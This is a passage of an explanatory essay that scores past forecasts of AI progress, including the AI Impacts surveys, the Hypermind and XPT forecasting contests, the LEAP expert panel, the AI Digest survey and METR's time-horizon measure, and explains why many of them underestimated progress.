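That makes five early, one on time and none late. The first two verdicts are the most debatable, because the 2016 forecasts were about AI outperforming humans and people can disagree about what makes a better translation or essay. Other tasks are even harder to judge. The 2023 respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of producing, by 2028, a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a popular musician, and whether it has done so depends on the listeners and the song.

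Most of the forecast dates have not yet passed, so the count of zero late milestones is less impressive than it looks. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to outperform people at driving a truck by 2027, at retail work by 2031, at writing a bestseller by 2049 and at surgery by 2053. Any of these could still be late. Truck driving and surgery also involve the physical world, as do robotaxis, and the public predictions about robotaxis did badly.

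Two of the five early results are about software and two are about mathematics. Each pair is likely to succeed or fail together, so the five results don't amount to five separate mistakes either. The mathematics forecasts were wrong by decades, but the software forecasts were not far off, because a 50% chance by 2028 allows for a good chance of success by 2026.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

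In the 2023 survey, researchers expected it to take 27 years for AI to be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, longer than for any other task. They expected it to take 17 years for wiring a new house and 19 for researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper. According to Todd, the median estimate for the mathematics task in the next survey, in December 2024, was about 2054, which is later than the 2050 implied by the previous year's answer. The two figures may not come from exactly the same calculation, but there is no sign that another year of progress had made researchers more optimistic about mathematics.

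OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months later. The proof shows that the equations describing fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November 2026 the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blowup can happen with no outside force. That month AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem and probably the most famous open question in mathematics until then.

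The wording of the survey question does not excuse the miss. A Millennium Prize problem was only an example of what would count, and AI's other recent solutions to open problems could count as well. The definition of "feasible" makes the miss slightly worse. A leading laboratory only had to be capable of solving such a problem within a year, so the task may have been feasible some months before September 2026.

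Researchers expected the wait to be about 29 years, but it was less than two, so their forecast was too long by a factor of about 17. Simon and Newell's chess prediction was too short by a factor of four.

A 50% date of 2054 still allows some chance of a solution by 2026. If the problem were equally likely to be solved in each year that it remained open, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. The real survey curve may have a different shape, so 4% is only a rough estimate. A 4% forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. One such result could be bad luck, but luck is a less plausible explanation when the same group of forecasts also put theorems of journal quality in the 2040s.

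Other forecasters also predicted too late a date, though they missed by less. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) opened two months before the survey. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, with about a 26% chance of a solution before 2030. They should have given a later date than the AI Impacts respondents, because Metaculus also required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. However, the group was small, and its members could update their answers after December 2024. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040.

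Todd's own forecast was a 7% chance by December 2027. He gives two reasons for the mistake. He did not expect AI to master FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, so quickly. He also thought there might be a large gap between solving such problems and having a new idea. Many of the survey's respondents may also have assumed such a gap, which would explain why they expected original mathematics to come so much later than coding. This is a guess, because AI Impacts did not ask them for their reasoning on this question.

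### Are these really forecasts?

A partial defence of the surveys is that they are meant to record what researchers believe, so it is unfair to score them like entries in a forecasting contest. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that the answers "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". Many respondents also gave quick answers to questions outside their specialty, with no reward for accuracy and no chance to compare notes or revise.

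AI Impacts kept its survey questions the same for eight years, so it could show that opinion among researchers changed sharply in 2023. This would have been hard to establish from interviews and speeches. A government can use the surveys to learn whether concern or optimism is growing among AI scientists, even if every forecast date is wrong.

This defence has limits, because the same paper calls its combined results "aggregate forecasts" and presents them as evidence about what will happen. Readers also cite 2047 as the date when experts expect human-level AI. People who use survey results as forecasts need to know how accurate similar forecasts have been.

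The wording effects also make it unclear whether researchers have an opinion about the date of full automation at all. The same population puts it in 2047 when the question mentions tasks and in 2116 when it mentions occupations. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" here, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, describes the 2023 results as full of contradictions. Changes over time in the answers to one fixed question are therefore more trustworthy than any particular date.

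AI Impacts could make the surveys easier to judge without changing them much. Half of the respondents already give probabilities for fixed periods, such as ten years, which anyone can score once the period ends. For the ten-year answers from 2016, that was in 2026. Scoring all of them, including those about tasks AI still can't do, would be a fairer test than scoring only the milestones AI has already reached.

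## The forecasting tournaments of 2021 and 2022

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys answered quickly and had nothing to gain from being right. Two contests that began in 2021 and 2022 offered prizes for accuracy and gave people time to research their answers, but most participants still underestimated AI progress.

### Four benchmarks on Hypermind

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Participants forecast the best score that any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems that require a written answer, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, and the other two benchmarks test computer vision.

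Participants gave a probability distribution for each score, so Steinhardt could check whether the result fell inside the range that they considered 90% likely.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

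If the four benchmarks were unrelated, well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more of these ranges only about 5% of the time. The true figure is higher because better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that their forecasts were so high. The best score nearly reached their 2025 forecast in the first year. The benchmark's creators had also expected slow progress, because they had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger and thought that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

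The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. Google published the record-setting result, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the date does not explain the whole error, because Minerva's score was also far above the forecasts for 2023 and 2024.

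Perhaps these forecasters were not very good, or did not try very hard. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, or about $20 per person for each yearly question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which made some ranges too narrow. However, Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH record in 2026. They had no limit on width, and still put only about a 25% chance on a score above 50% four years later.

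Few people had reason to expect an error in this direction. According to an analysis on Open Philanthropy's website, a July 2021 study of 64 resolved AI questions had found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

### What changed in the second year

By 30 June 2023 the record was 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares these results with several sets of forecasts from the previous summer, including Steinhardt's own. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were close to the middle. The combined forecast on Metaculus was similar to Steinhardt's but slightly better.

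The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. In the summer of 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%. The forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt to submit their forecasts and could have read his reasoning online.

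According to *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt's research group spent only one hour listing considerations, looking up facts, making forecasts, discussing them and revising them. For MATH, the group listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better ways of prompting them to reason step by step, and estimated how many points each might add. Most of these improvements happened. Steinhardt had forgotten that new models would also train on more data, which raises scores too.

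Two good results are weak evidence of skill, particularly when forecasters score their own forecasts. But they show that the second year of progress was foreseeable, at least to people who had just seen the first.

Sarma and colleagues cite Steinhardt's contest as evidence that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress. The evidence about experts is weaker than this suggests. In 2022 Steinhardt thought experts had done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters, but he based this on informal conversations, not recorded forecasts. When experts later gave formal forecasts with some money at stake, he thought they did fairly well, and better than the generalists.

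Forecasters may also have been predicting results that some people already knew. A commenter on Steinhardt's post who took part in both contests skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before OpenAI published it.

The original forecasts for later years were much too low. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters expected the MATH record to reach 52% by the middle of 2025, but it was already 94.8% by the end of 2024, according to Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. Measured in log-odds, the forecasters had predicted about half of the progress.

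### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the second, much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate or existential risk in general. Its main subject was the chance of disasters that could kill much or all of humanity, but it also included many short-range questions about technology.

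According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants in the tournament first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated again and submitted new forecasts.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030. Participants can't wait until 2100 for a prize, and no one would be alive to collect one for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions. This method rewards participants for predicting each other's answers. The organisers also gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

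The tournament had limited AI expertise. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that only five AI experts answered one of the main AGI questions and nine answered another. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. In an account quoted in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, he adds that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype, and that 59 questions were too many for a proper debate about any of them.

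Debate and extra time did help with one question. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the superforecasters first gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, apparently because they had not taken Minerva's 50% into account. By October they had raised their forecasts considerably. One participant cited the Hypermind contest results in their notes as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

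### The 2025 scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, counting each part of a multi-part question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long passages of text.

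| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad forecast is the simplest of these to score because it had a yes-or-no outcome, and AI did reach the gold standard by the 2025 deadline, in July of that year. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, so their Brier scores are (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. Both are very poor, since the worst possible score is 1, and they look similar. The logarithmic scores, −3.77 and −2.45, show more clearly that the experts thought the event nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did.

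Events with a probability of 8.6% happen about one time in twelve, and the experts' figure was close to Paul Christiano's in the bet with Yudkowsky. Participants also made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. By about May 2025, traders in the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance of gold by the end of the year at 82%, for a Brier score of 0.03. The traders had two and a half more years of evidence, so their better score is a poor measure of relative skill.

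The experts gave all four outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters did. That favours the experts, though the four results are linked. So few AI experts answered some questions that one or two people could have changed the group's figure a good deal.

Forecasts of AI training costs were also too low. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. *The Extinction Tournament* notes that by mid-2023 a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

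### Why experts did not win overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of participants.

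Climate technology helps to explain how experts could do better on AI without doing better overall. Here the forecasters expected too much progress, and the experts were further from the truth than the superforecasters:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

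The forecasts for carbon capture were too high by factors of 32 and 60. In both fields, the specialists expected faster change than the generalists did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AGI researchers in Armstrong's breakdown showed the same pattern.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat either of two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. But AI progressed quickly. The MATH record was about 50% when participants made their final forecasts, and "no change" would have been wrong by more than 40 points at the end of 2024. Average accuracy across 38 mixed questions can therefore be much higher or lower than accuracy on the AI questions.

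The crowd's median forecast beat its members' individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of "no change", but it did not beat a forecast that extended the trend. Combining forecasts works because people's separate mistakes partly cancel. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53, while their average forecast of 30% scores a better 0.49. But combining forecasts cannot remove a mistake that nearly everyone makes. If most people in a group give the Olympiad gold a chance below 10%, their median forecast will also be below 10%.

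### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that short-range scores would show whose long-range forecasts to believe. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

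Correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate.

One reason is that the people most and least concerned about AI made surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to the tournament's report. If a worried and an unworried forecaster both expect a score of 80% on some benchmark, the result cannot show which of them is right about extinction.

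The two groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after AI became very capable. Both thought AGI would probably exist by 2100. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume it would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction from AI rose only to 1%, still well below the experts' figure. A forecaster could predict benchmark scores very well and have no special insight into whether people could control such a system or how a conflict with it would end.

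Even the long-range outcome may provide little evidence about which forecasts were better. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction from AI a 3% chance will have given survival a 97% chance, and one who gave extinction 0.38% will have given survival 99.62%. The second probability is only 1.03 times the first.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite the prizes for good arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinion when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In line with this, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

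Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more ordinary explanations. The debates took place in written comment threads, where a reply could take more than a week, and people lost motivation. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These accounts don't contradict Karger and colleagues, but they leave it unclear whether a better-designed debate would have changed more minds.

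The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This is not strong evidence that the risk is low, because guessing what a typical participant thinks is easier for someone with typical views.

### Whom to trust

On most short-range questions, combining many people's forecasts instead of relying on one person's mattered much more than choosing between superforecasters and experts. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups of forecasters.

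For AI benchmarks, there is a modest case for giving extra weight to AI specialists who are practised at writing down probabilities. A good general forecasting record is not enough. Metaculus did best in Steinhardt's comparison, but a March 2023 analysis found that its Brier score on some AI questions was worse than its average across all subjects.

The 2025 scores give no reason to prefer either side's forecasts of extinction risk, so people have to judge the arguments themselves. Some questions that resolve in 2030 may be more revealing because the groups disagree about them. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, while AI experts gave 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.

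## One-year forecasts and expert panels in 2025 and 2026

One of the most accurate sets of AI forecasts came from volunteers. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest invited its newsletter readers and X followers to forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, 421 people answered. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030, much sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys expected. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

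Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close to the results. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, so the table gives the best scores before and after that announcement.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
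| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | no new score | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer chores) | 24.5% | no new score | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code the AI starts with, and 1 matches a solution by human experts.) The median forecast was closer to the result than a forecast of "no change" on all five, even when "no change" is measured from the higher scores after o3.

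### Errors that cancelled out

The FrontierMath forecast was within a point of the result, but it combined answers from two groups that were both further off. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The AI Futures Project counts 138 forecasters in the first group and 275 in the second, and a different mix would have produced a worse forecast.

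The coding and hacking forecasts also missed in opposite directions. Measured in log-odds, respondents predicted about half the actual progress on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and about twice the actual progress after o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The AI Futures Project describes the group as "about right on benchmarks", which is fair for the five benchmarks together but generous for some individually.

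A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts in writing. On Cybench, some expected the tasks to be hard and did not extrapolate the trend. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on a hacking test looks dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies work especially hard to raise their scores, and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI considers these good arguments and finds it slightly puzzling that the record stopped at 81%. Some people forecast RE-Bench scores above about 1.8, which was the theoretical maximum according to information in the survey itself.

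Respondents could also give a range they considered 80% likely to contain the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it, so they were about the right width. For the revenue of AI companies, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

### Revenue, risk and public concern

The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue here is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

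Part of this error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting value of $4.7 billion that relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which removes roughly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The other half arose because respondents underestimated the companies' growth, as revenue rose by a factor of nearly five in a year.

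Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. Cotra reports on Planned Obsolescence having forecast about $17 billion. Cotra at first blamed misreading the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, which did come to about $17 billion. But Cotra had probably multiplied the survey's starting value by a growth rate, in which case the misreading made no difference. Few other respondents seem to have misread the question. Of 33 written explanations, nine referred to annualised revenue and only two clearly referred to full-year revenue.

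Respondents overestimated public concern about AI, as the comparison with "no change" showed. A few expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, some of them because they thought job losses and safety fears would alarm people.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave this a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. On weapons, many respondents argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's rule also covered models that give meaningful help to people with only basic training, and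 GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues more broadly that people with good records in forecasting AI earned them largely by taking trends in capabilities seriously, and that this method often fails for politics, the economy and culture.

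### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute asks the same people new questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. By November 2025, 339 experts had taken part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twelve of them had been on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

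Each survey, or "wave", has five or six questions with resolution rules and, where possible, past data. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, panelists usually give a median, a value they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and one they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They also explain their reasoning. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

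LEAP therefore avoids several weaknesses of the AI Impacts surveys, but its results can still be skewed by who chooses to answer. In the first wave, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement to direct resources towards improving the world, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. When the institute gave some answers more weight to correct for these differences, its main results barely changed.

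The experts' forecasts were cautious by the standards of AI company leaders, and AI has already overtaken several of them:

| Question | When the panel answered | Median expert forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 75% by 2030 | About 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | August–September 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 | September 2026 |
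| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |

Only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more on FrontierMath by 2030. It reached that level a little over a year after they answered.

About a year before OpenAI published its solution, experts put the chance of the event in the Millennium Prize question at 60% by 2040. If they thought the event equally likely in each year that it had not yet happened, that forecast implies only about a 6% chance in the first year. The 60% figure looks more reasonable, and it would earn a Brier score of 0.16 for an event that happened. The experts also disagreed widely. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a quarter of the 277 experts surveyed put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

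The programming forecast failed fastest, though the test was very small. A commenter on the institute's post noted that the hard section had 15 problems, and that the four leading models had each solved one when the panel answered. The forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems, and the forecast for 2030 meant five. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five. The commenter added that earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so only two of GPT-5.2's five were new for AI, but the question was about the best single model. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

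### A panelist marks his own forecasts

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has since scored his own answers. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 23% at the end of 2026. All three forecasts were higher than most other panelists', but the two for 2026 were still too low. He gives the LiveCodeBench Pro record at the end of 2025 as 53%, not 33%. The test's problems change over time, so the two figures may come from different sets of problems. The results for his other three forecasts are within the ranges he gave, or could still be.

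He gives two reasons for the misses. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points instead of log-odds, which made a rise from a low score look smaller than it was. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

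One of the panel's misses was about how much people use AI at work. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but Todd puts the result at 5.7%. The institute had shown them a starting value of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper, and a later version implied about 4.1%. On these figures, the panelists overestimated growth, predicting that use would double when it grew by about 40%. Their forecast was still too low because the starting value was too low.

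### The panel's views in 2026

In the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, most of the increase that the experts expected by December had already happened. Todd's forecast was 6 hours.

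The experts' forecasts for later years also fit poorly with their forecast for 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours before the end of 2027. But the median expert expected eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. Medians from two questions need not agree perfectly, but many experts seem to have expected fast progress to continue for the rest of the year and then slow sharply.

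The same wave asked about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercial AI system that does nearly all non-physical professional work better than 90% of the people in each job, at no more than five times the cost. The widely quoted median date of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave only an 80% chance of that. Without this assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% in the late 2050s, based on a rough interpolation between the experts' answers. The AI Digest volunteers had a median of 2030 for HLMI, which is a harder standard because it seems to include physical work.

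The panel's own opinion will decide how the AGI question resolves, rather than a direct test of what AI can do. LEAP similarly asked in 2025 whether panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. On average, experts gave "rapid" a 23% chance and "slow" 28%. Asking for the panel's verdict lets the institute score the answers, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that predicting this verdict is a different task from predicting AI progress and has a different correct answer. The institute changed the wording of its report but said that its main findings still stood.

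Over nine months the panelists slightly raised their ratings of AI's likely effect on society by 2040. They gave these ratings in the first and eighth waves, using a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 74% of participants moved by no more than one point, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. This is a small change for a period in which AI had overtaken the panel's programming forecast for 2030. Panelists may have doubted that high benchmark scores would change society much by 2040.

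The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert also gives a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released them.

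### Why the volunteers did better than the experts

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest volunteers expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of that year. In August, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less than he did. The experts gave lower numbers even though they had about eight more months of evidence and were forecasting for a date one year later.

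Part of the gap between the groups is probably because the AI Digest survey attracted people who expected fast progress, and progress was fast. But this doesn't explain who did well within the survey. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The AI Futures Project says that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030, but people with later dates forecast the benchmarks equally well, so the results barely favour either view. Technical knowledge doesn't explain the gap between the groups, since LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts.

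The volunteers also had an easier task in one respect, because they forecast only one year ahead. Forecasts for 2030 give small errors in the growth rate more time to build up. But the experts' forecasts of programming and time horizons for the end of 2026 covered about a year or less, and AI reached or nearly reached both forecast levels within weeks.

Timing seems to matter more. Two-thirds of the volunteers answered just after o3 had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, so they had just seen how quickly scores could rise. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI later measured no more than 18.7%, and starting from that figure would have been a reason to forecast a lower score. The volunteers' forecasts covered the year to December 2025, before FrontierMath scores rose from 40% to 94% in nine months. Everyone's forecasts have done worse in 2026. Cotra, who had been too optimistic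 about most benchmarks in 2025, was about 80% confident that at the end of 2026 AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science, but AI produced mathematics of that standard within the year.

The AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The results will show whether the volunteers can repeat their success in a year of faster progress. Revenue may well beat expectations again. Cotra forecast $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2026, and LEAP's superforecasters forecast $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Those two companies had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd.

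The record of forecasts for 2026 is still lopsided, though, because a forecast for December that is too low can be proved wrong in May, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year ends. The institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the whole panel, so the misses people discuss are mostly forecasts that AI has already surpassed. Todd thinks his own revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may be too high.

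## Forecasts from trend lines and detailed scenarios

Trend forecasts leave less to judgement than surveys or panels do. The best-known trend in AI is the growth of METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. METR starts with tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Before METR added longer tasks in November 2026, the set had 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation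 and validity of AI time horizons*).

Each AI system then attempts every task, normally six times. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length for a human, and *α* and *β* are numbers fitted to each system's results. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by *β*. The 50% time horizon is the length at which *p* is one half. At that length the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*.

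OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post. Those two points determine the whole curve (with *t* in minutes, *α* is about 4.0 and *β* about 0.56), which gives GPT-5 about a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task. GPT-5's success rate varies much more between individual tasks than this smooth curve suggests. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

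METR then plots the horizons against the systems' release dates and fits an exponential curve, which gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth. In March 2025 METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, and both fitted much worse.

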